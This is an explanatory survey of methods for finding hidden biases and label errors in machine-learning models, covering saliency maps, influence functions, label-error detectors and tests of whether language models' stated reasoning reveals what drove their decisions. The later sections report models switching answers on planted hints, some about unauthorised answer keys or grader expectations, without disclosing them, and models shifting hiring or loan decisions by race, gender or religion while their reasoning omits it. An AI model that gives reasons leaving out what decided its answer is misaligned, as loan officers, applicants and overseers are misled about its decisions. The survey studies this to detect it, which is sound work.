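| Adebayo and colleagues, tag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maps show it, but also mark it for clean models |
| Adebayo and colleagues, blur | Yes | Barely | Yes | Maps and TCAV mostly miss it |
| Adebayo and colleagues, untagged images | No | Yes | No | Maps differ from a clean model's, with nothing to identify the cause |
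| Cardozo and colleagues | Classifier learned from examples | Mostly | Some | 57% to 100% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best correlations of 0.66 (BERT) and 0.32 (Qwen3-4B) |

The fourth row changes two conditions at once. The engineer doesn't know about the tag, and she never sees a tagged image. In practice, an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may still see tagged images. If 5% of the hospital's images have the tag and she draws 59 at random, she has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The wolf experiment suggests that people can often name a visible signal once an explanation marks it. So the similarity scores for untagged images probably understate what an engineer could find in a good sample of real data.

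She would still face the false alarms, so after noticing that the explanation highlights the tag, she would need to erase the tag and rerun the model before drawing a conclusion. If the signal were a blur instead, looking at more images would not help much, since she might never notice what they had in common.

In the loan example, the form's version number would be easier to find than a hospital tag, because every application has one. A pattern spread over several columns would be more like the blur. For example, if one branch rounded all its figures to the nearest thousand, a model could identify the branch from the rounding, while the explanation listed income, debt and savings.

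### Searching for signals that nobody has named

Some newer methods try to list suspected biases automatically. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a search for outliers, meaning images whose explanations or internal representations look unlike the rest. Sticking plasters in some photographs of skin lesions are a known example. They appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Once a person recognises a group of such images, the method uses it to define a concept, finds more images that fit the concept, and repeats the process. The search relies on differences between images, so if every image in a class had the same tag, none would stand out from the others in that class.

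*SPELUNKA* (2026) starts from image captions instead. One AI model writes a caption for each image, another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and the program merges synonyms. It then checks which of these terms the model under test associates with a given query. The search can't find anything the captions leave out, so it might well find a hospital tag but would probably miss a slight blur.

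For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, go from suspicion to proof without using attributions at all. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains the word *never*". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
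3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Another language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program measures whether the classifier's probability for the label falls.

The last step matters because a model may not use every pattern in its data. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but that alone does not show that a classifier relies on the word. Of ten patterns that reached the later steps, the program confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. It confirmed none on a sentiment task, which is some evidence that it does not automatically confirm the language model's suggestions.

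The confirmed patterns included negation and word overlap between the two sentences. Researchers had documented both shortcuts years earlier, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text describing them. A harder test would be to plant an arbitrary pattern in unpublished data and see whether the program proposes it.

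## Tracing errors and biased labels to the training data

A feature attribution covers only the input, so it can point to a planted tag or a telltale word but not to a wrong training label, such as a default that a clerk recorded against a borrower who had repaid in full.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps change when a label is wrong. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs and trained a network on them. They then compared its maps of the mislabelled photographs with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. In a study with 54 people, participants rejected the model trained on the bad labels, but overwhelmingly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

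Training-data attribution looks in a more promising place, since it ranks the training records themselves.

### How influence functions work

Because retraining without each record in turn is too slow, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from 1970s statistics. Reduce the record's weight by a tiny amount, work out how the model's parameters start to move, and assume they would keep moving that way until the record was gone. For a training record $z$ and a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, the estimated change in the test case's loss (the model's error on it) is

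$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's parameters, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is what they would be without the record, and $n$ is the number of training records. The last term, the gradient of the record's own loss, measures how much that loss changes with each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives averaged over the training data, and it measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Its inverse gives a record more effect in directions where the other records constrain the parameters less. The first gradient converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss. If the result is negative, deleting the record would reduce the loss on that test case.

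Consider a simple model that predicts the same number, $\theta$, for everyone. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$, it learns the average. Suppose nine records equal 5 and a typing error makes the tenth 15, so $\theta = 6$. The gradient for the bad record is $6 - 15 = -9$ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in $\theta$ from deleting that record is $-9/10 = -0.9$. The true change is $-1$. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all ten records when only nine would remain.

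The shortfall grows with the number of records deleted. If five of the ten records were 15, $\theta$ would be 10. The five estimates add up to a change of $-2.5$, but deleting all five records would change $\theta$ by $-5$. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) developed a correction for groups for this reason in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*.

The derivation also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and training often stops partway down one. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the Hessian and approximated the product with its inverse. On an image network with only 2,616 parameters, their estimates for the 100 most influential records had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. Networks in use today have millions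 or billions of parameters, so researchers approximate more heavily. A popular alternative, TracIn, drops the Hessian and adds up products of gradients from copies of the model saved during training.

Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough for accurate calculations. They ranked records by the effect of taking one extra training step on each record, then by the effect of giving it slightly more weight and retraining to the optimum. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

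### Finding scattered errors

Koh and Liang looked for wrong labels without trusted test cases by measuring each training record's self-influence, which is its influence on the model's error on that same record. In the averaging example, the size of the self-influence is 81 for the typing error and 1 for each correct record.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" describes a test on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails, after a random 10% of the labels had been flipped. A simulated reviewer checked emails in order of self-influence, which estimates how much the model's error on an email would rise if that email were removed from training, and corrected the wrong labels. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random. The result held over 40 repeats.

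Training loss is a serious alternative to self-influence because it measures something similar. In the averaging example, self-influence is twice the loss, so the two rankings are identical. *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020) compared methods for finding wrong labels and recommended training loss. Influence did better only when the model had failed to learn the task. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors that use only a model's outputs. No detector was best in every case, but the most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all of training, then measured how far the recorded label's probability was below that of the most probable other label.

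Both loss and self-influence deteriorate if training goes on too long. A large network eventually memorises its wrong labels, and then it predicts them as confidently as the right ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, proved why this hides the errors. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the gradient of the record's loss is

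$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the margin between the recorded label and the others. As the network memorises the label, $p$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero, taking self-influence with it. But dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor $1-p$ and leaves the pattern of which parameters the record pulls on.

Their method, the label-swap audit, uses that pattern to find mislabeled examples. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" has a pattern that fits neither the typical dog nor the typical cat. The program changes the label to the closest other class, recomputes the pattern, and flags the photograph if the new pattern fits better.

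The table compares methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows results for a set of small photographs in which human annotators got 40% of the labels wrong.

| Score | What it needs | Mean AUC over 22 image tests | AUC on the 40% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Finished model | 0.838 | 0.757 |
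| Self-influence | Finished model | 0.827 | 0.747 |
| Label-swap audit | Finished model | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| TracIn | Copies saved during training | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| Training loss, read early | Copy saved after two passes through the data | not given | 0.980 |

The audit is the best choice for someone who has only the finished model, but someone who can save an early copy may not need it. In seven of the eight tests that report results for both methods, ranking examples by their loss after two training passes beat the audit of the finished model. But these networks had already trained on a large general collection of images, so they learned the new classes quickly. In a network that learns more slowly, a high early loss may just mean that the network hasn't learned that kind of example yet.

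When 20% of the labels on the same photographs were flipped at random, the audit flagged about 94% of the wrong labels. On the two hardest sets of human labels, it found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the set and the network, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 image tests, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The audit did much worse on text, with a mean AUC of 0.723. On one set of news articles with 37% wrong labels, the audit of RoBERTa flagged only about 1% of the examples.

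Researchers with some trusted labels can also rank training examples by how much they harm predictions on cases known to be right. Li, Zhao and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on 45,000 photographs and kept 5,000 others with verified labels. A perfect ranking would have placed half of the flipped labels in its top tenth. TracIn's top tenth contained about 27% of them when the researchers measured harm by the loss on the verified photographs, and about 42% when they used the model's raw score for the correct class. The same change lowered the Hessian-based method's share from about 33% to 25%.

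The choice of what to base the rankings on mattered even more when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions with worked explanations. They gave some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Rankings based on the model's score for the answer were good at finding the wrong answers, while rankings based on the explanation's text were nearly useless for that. For one of the methods, the explanation-based ranking was better at finding mismatched explanations. An investigator therefore gets the best results when they know what kind of error to look for.

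### Errors that follow a pattern

Detectors miss some kinds of label error more often than others. On a dataset with 100 classes, Li, Fan and colleagues detected 54% of the human errors that confused unrelated classes but only 28% of those that confused similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, found that self-influence was the best of four influence-based scores at finding randomly flipped labels, but became substantially worse when all the errors were in one class. For object detection, where a label includes the position of each object in a picture, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that every method tested performed poorly on real errors, unlike the artificial ones in earlier tests.

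All these detectors rely on disagreement between a wrong label and the labels of similar examples. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tests whether such a method can find label bias. One experiment used handwritten fours and nines, with a random 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. Ranking training images by how much they harmed predictions on misclassified test images worked very well, and one threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped labels while flagging only 0.40% of the others. But the method could rely on disagreement here because there were four correctly labelled nines for every flipped one. The errors affected nines more than fours, which is part of what label bias means, but they were still scattered at random among the nines. The method was much weaker on chest X-rays, where only three of the ten most harmful training images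 in the example shown had flipped labels.

Another test by Myrtakis and colleagues comes closer to a systematic error. They added a small batch of clothing pictures to a set of handwritten digits and labelled them all as the same digit. The network learned to give the clothing that label with 100% accuracy, and none of the four scores separated these pictures from the real digits.

### Why label bias leaves no trace

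Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest need. It has no measure of need, so it trains a model to predict next year's spending on each patient, much as one US health-care algorithm did. Patients in group B find it harder to get appointments, so their recorded spending is always 2 units lower than that of group A patients with the same need.

| | Patient in group A | Patient in group B |
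|---|---|---|
| True need | 10 | 10 |
| Last year's spending (input) | 10 | 8 |
| Next year's spending (label) | 10 | 8 |
| Prediction | 10 | 8 |
| Error against the label | 0 | 0 |
| Error against true need | 0 | −2 |

The model learns that next year's spending will equal last year's, which is true for both patients. If the average prediction is 9, SHAP scores last year's spending $+1$ for the first patient and $-1$ for the second, which faithfully describes the model.

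Influence functions add no information here. The model fits every training record exactly, so the gradient of each record's loss is zero and the formula gives every record an influence of zero. The formula multiplies the training record's gradient by the test case's, so the result would still be zero if the hospital used a patient with a known need of 10 as the test case. Real spending data is noisier, so some records would rank high, but they would belong to patients whose spending was unusual that year.

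At a second hospital, patients in group B get appointments as easily as anyone else, and the second patient's need really is 8. The recorded data and the model are identical to the first hospital's, so the SHAP scores, influence rankings and anything else computed from the data and model are identical too. Yet only the first hospital is treating group B unfairly. Telling the two hospitals apart requires information from outside the records, such as clinical examinations of a sample of patients from each group.

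The bias would leave some trace if the model used an input that the bias had not affected. If the only input were a count of diagnoses, equal for the two patients, and the groups were the same size, the best prediction would be 9 for both. Every record would have an error of the same size, so ranking individual records by error still wouldn't single any out. But comparing average errors by group would show that group B always costs less than predicted. That would be a good reason to investigate, although the hospital still couldn't tell whether group B was getting too little care or had milder cases of the same illnesses.

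### Searching for responsible groups

Label bias affects whole groups, so it makes sense to rank groups of training records instead of single ones. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher to do this. The user first chooses a fairness measure $F$, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups on test data. Gopher then searches through groups that a few simple conditions can describe, and estimates how much the disparity would shrink if the model were retrained without each one. A group $S$ gets the score

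$$R(S) = \frac{F(\hat\theta) - F(\hat\theta_{-S})}{F(\hat\theta)}$$

which is the share of the disparity that disappears with the group. Pradhan and colleagues call any group with a positive score a root cause, provided its removal doesn't reverse the disparity.

On a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the model favoured older people. Women aged 45 and over made up 5% of the training data, and removing them reduced the disparity by 55.2%. When the researchers inspected the groups that Gopher had listed, they found older people who were mostly labelled "low risk". Those labels could still be correct, since the customers may well have repaid their loans, and even perfectly accurate records can be a root cause under this definition.

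The labels in one census dataset on income are faulty. They are supposed to show whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, but for married people they reflect household income. Because the data include more married men than married women, this error makes men look richer. The top groups of training records that Gopher found involved gender and marital status, which would give an investigator a useful clue, but the explanation for the pattern came from earlier research on the dataset. The test used a small neural network, and Gopher's influence estimates greatly understated the effect of removing a group. Pradhan and colleagues therefore report the results of actual retraining for the groups it found.

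Gopher can explain only a disparity that the chosen measure detects, and many measures use the recorded labels. Suppose each group at the first hospital has three patients, with needs of 8, 10 and 12. Recorded spending is 8, 10 and 12 in group A and 6, 8 and 10 in group B. The hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted spending is at least 10, so two patients in group A and one in group B qualify.

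| Share offered extra care | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all patients | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Among patients with recorded spending of at least 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Among patients with true need of at least 10 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The second row is a standard measure called equal opportunity, calculated from the recorded labels. It shows no disparity, so Gopher would have nothing to explain. The first row can be calculated without labels and shows a gap, but it would show the same gap at the second hospital, where group B is healthier. Only the third row measures the harm, and calculating it requires the true needs, which the hospital never recorded.

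Even with the right measure, deleting records would not help here. Next year's spending equals last year's in every record, so a linear model retrained on any reasonable subset learns the same rule, and every group of records gets a score of zero. Pradhan and colleagues also describe an earlier method, DUTI, that searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model correct on a set of trusted cases. Clinical examinations could supply the trusted cases, but once the hospital has those results, it can compare them with the model's predictions and see the gap of 2 directly. The hospital would also need to add a better input, because a model given only past spending can't distinguish a patient in group A with a need of 8 from one in group B with a need of 10.

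### People missing from the training set

Someone could check a record with a biased label, but people left out of the dataset have no records, so a ranking of existing records cannot include them.

Koh and Liang deliberately created such a case. They used hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those children had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which raised the readmission rate for children in the data from three out of 24 to three out of four. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

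The model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. Influence functions were more informative. They showed that, for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential on the prediction as any other patient.

This is a success, since anyone who learns that a prediction depends on four people has reason to distrust it. But the ranking could not show that 20 other children had existed, or that they had stayed out of hospital. Four children with three readmissions could equally be an accurate sample of a very sick group. If the researchers had removed all 24 children, the ranking would still have listed the most influential patients, all of them older. The researchers knew that the model was failing children only because the test set included children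 with correct outcomes. If the test set had had the same gap, there would have been no errors to trace.

The bank's data has a gap of this kind because the bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused. If it has always refused people with irregular incomes, an influence ranking for a new applicant with an irregular income can list only borrowers with regular incomes.

Pradhan and colleagues note that adding the right records, like removing the wrong ones, can reduce a disparity, but they leave the search for records to add to future work. They also cite methods that count the training records with each combination of features and report the combinations that have few. Those methods could have warned the hospital that its training data included few children. To find out how many there should have been, the hospital would have to compare that data with a list of everyone it had treated.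 For the bank, finding out what its data lacked would mean lending to some of the people it normally refuses.

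## What language models leave out of their stated reasons

People outside the company that built a large language model almost never have the training records that training-data attribution requires, but they can ask the model for its reasons. For example, a loan officer can give the model an application and get a recommendation along with several paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning.

A language model's written reasoning is output, like its recommendation, and may not record what influenced the decision. It can also influence the decision, because the model generates each word from the words before it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that inserted ready-made reasoning into a model's own. This reliably changed the answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the insertion, even when it was extreme and obviously responsible. Qwen3-235B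 mentioned extreme insertions only 17.9% of the time, and plausible ones much more often.

### Hidden-cue tests

To find out whether a model's stated reasons leave something out, researchers need a factor that they know affected the answer. In a hidden-cue test, that factor is a hint they add themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

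*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with added cues to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. The cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed the models' answers but did not appear in their stated reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

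Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation; two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

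DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and the table shows how much it varies with the definition. The last column comes from a second procedure, which passed any reasoning that contained phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

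| Hint | Answers switched, out of 5,976 | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
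| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always referred to the professor, but Claude judged that the reasoning relied on the professor only about half the time. In the other cases, it may have mentioned the professor's opinion and then given a separate argument for the same answer. That would be enough disclosure for a reader looking for suspicious inputs, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what decided the answer.

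The 35.5% disclosure rate in the first row may understate how often models disclose a hint that influenced them. A model can switch to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, which leaves no influence to disclose. Young's sixth kind of hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50%. The same correction would raise the rates in the other rows by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

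Someone who reads only the final response is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Young searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final response separately, and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. But the questions asked for exactly one answer, and a response that is little more than a letter gives no reasons at all. Evidence of suppression would have to come from responses that gave reasons but left out the hint.

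Hidden-cue tests also become less informative as models improve. They can use only the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier models fall for such hints less and less often. The paper quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". This was not yet a problem for the open-weight models in Young's test, where the five written hints changed about a third of all answers. Even a model that ignores planted hints could still respond to an applicant's surname, and these tests would not detect that.

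### Race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés, with names changed to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, male or female, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings.

With short, simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps persisted after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's company description, which they had suspected was the cause.

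Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords wherever the gap was statistically significant, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent group, but its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

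Zero out of 63 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The instruction not to discriminate may also have discouraged any mention of race or gender, so the rate could be higher without it. Still, a reader can't detect the bias by reading the reasons one at a time. The weaknesses the model lists for a rejected candidate may be real, but the reader can't see that the same weaknesses did not prevent an interview when the name was different.

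In one setting, writing out the reasoning changed the models' decisions. With Meta's description in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when Karvonen and Marks added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. So the reasoning can affect a decision without being a complete record of it.

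### Searching for factors that nobody has named

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three tasks: the same hiring data, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Their program works as follows:

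1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30, without seeing the tested model's responses, and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, the language model also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Another model rejects factors whose edits would change something else as well, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
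3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a factor as a justification in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that factor.
4. The program makes two versions of about 200 applications, one with the factor and one without, and the tested model decides on both. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions, the program drops it.
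5. A statistical test checks whether those differences favour one version. The program then reports the factor, gives up on it, or repeats the last two steps with more applications, until it has used them all.

The statistical test is necessary because a language model can give different decisions when it reads the same application twice, so one differing pair is not proof, as it would be for a conventional credit model. McNemar's test therefore compares the number of pairs that changed in each direction:

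$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the model approved only the version with the factor, and $n_-$ is the number in which it approved only the version without it. If the factor has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors tested, because testing many factors would produce some false alarms.

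In the paper's main example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application and as a concern outweighed by good credit when approving it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

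The reported p-value, about one in a million, implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The overall shift is real, but because so many changes went the other way, an applicant whose decision changed with the sentence about religion could not be sure that religion was the reason.

The table gives some of the larger shifts, in percentage points.

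| Task | Model | Favoured version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black candidate | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Better Spanish | 4.0 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 |
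| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Name that does not sound white | 5.8 |

Across all three tasks, the program reported shifts of 1.5 to 6.0 points. The gender shifts always favoured women, and the race shifts always favoured minorities. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks, although they found larger gaps. About a third of the shifts have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is surprising for results that passed such a strict test, so individual entries should be read with some caution.

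Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. An employer might have a good reason to prefer candidates who speak Spanish. In this case the job description did not mention languages, and a follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to an additional language. The program can't judge whether a factor is legitimate, so someone who knows the job has to decide.

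### What the search can miss

The program tests only factors that a person or a model has proposed. After reading 30 loan applications, the language model in the first step would probably suggest gender but would be less likely to suggest one branch's habit of rounding its figures. People can add their own suggestions, but they may miss the same factors.

The program can also drop a factor that the reasoning mentions and dismisses. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentioned applicants' demographics, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, so the program would not report the factor even if it changed the decisions. Yet falsely denying that a factor mattered could mislead a loan officer more than leaving it out. Of 30 factors that the program reported for the other six models, it dropped 10 for Grok because the reasoning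 mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not significant.

The program could also make the opposite error. If the reasoning includes something associated with a group, such as membership of a particular club, but doesn't name the group, the program would count the group as unmentioned. An attentive reader might still recognise the proxy.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. In half of the 80 tests, they told the model to hide the bias from its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it counted related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as mentions of the bias. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender effect every time but an effect of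 English proficiency only four times, so a single run can miss some biases.

### Stated reasons can still help predict decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in one or two features and predicts what the first model will decide. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

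$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 6/20, or 30%. The test should remain useful as models improve because it does not require the model to be swayed by a hint.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. On 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the score ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average score was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

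Most of this gain did not require inside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. Across the five model families, other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. The remaining difference was consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged information about themselves. But much of the benefit seems to come from having a sensible argument for the answer, since different models probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

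Some explanations made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

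These results are compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' results because the two methods measure different things. Mayne and colleagues average over all the changes between similar cases, most of which involve ordinary features such as chest pain or income. Arcuschin and colleagues look for factors that the reasoning leaves out, however small their effect. Their results also suggest that the reasoning covers a lot, because the check for mentions removed about 97% of the factors proposed for QwQ-32B on the loan task.

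The loan example shows how little an omission can affect the average. Suppose explanations that discuss income and debt raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, a score of 30%. Suppose also that changing an applicant's religion changes 4% of decisions, and that religion differs in one pair out of ten. Fully disclosing the effect of religion would add at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, raising the score to 32%. A bank could reasonably use the explanations to understand how the model treats debt and still learn nothing about how it treats religion. For the same reason, Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

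Researchers tested whether explanations were more misleading when a protected characteristic changed. In an income-prediction task, changing race, sex or age made no clear difference, while changing education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely. This is some evidence against large omissions in this task, but the test was not designed to detect shifts of a few percentage points.

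### Reading internal activity instead

If a factor affects a decision without appearing in the reasoning, it must still affect the numbers that the network computes along the way. Karvonen and Marks used these numbers to reduce the gaps in hiring. They ran open-weight models on simple artificial scenarios that differed in race or gender, and averaged the internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction $u$ in the space of possible activity. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activity $v$ to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

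$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far the activity lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint. If activity for white candidates averaged 4 on this scale and activity for Black candidates averaged 2, the edit would set both to 3 and leave the rest of the activity unchanged.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names that suggested race but mentioned a university, such as Morehouse College, that most people associate with Black students. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the university, because the direction came from separate scenarios unrelated to universities. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3.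 But this method works only for factors that someone has named, and it requires access to the model's internals.

More recent methods try to find out what a model's internal activity represents without starting from a list of things to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

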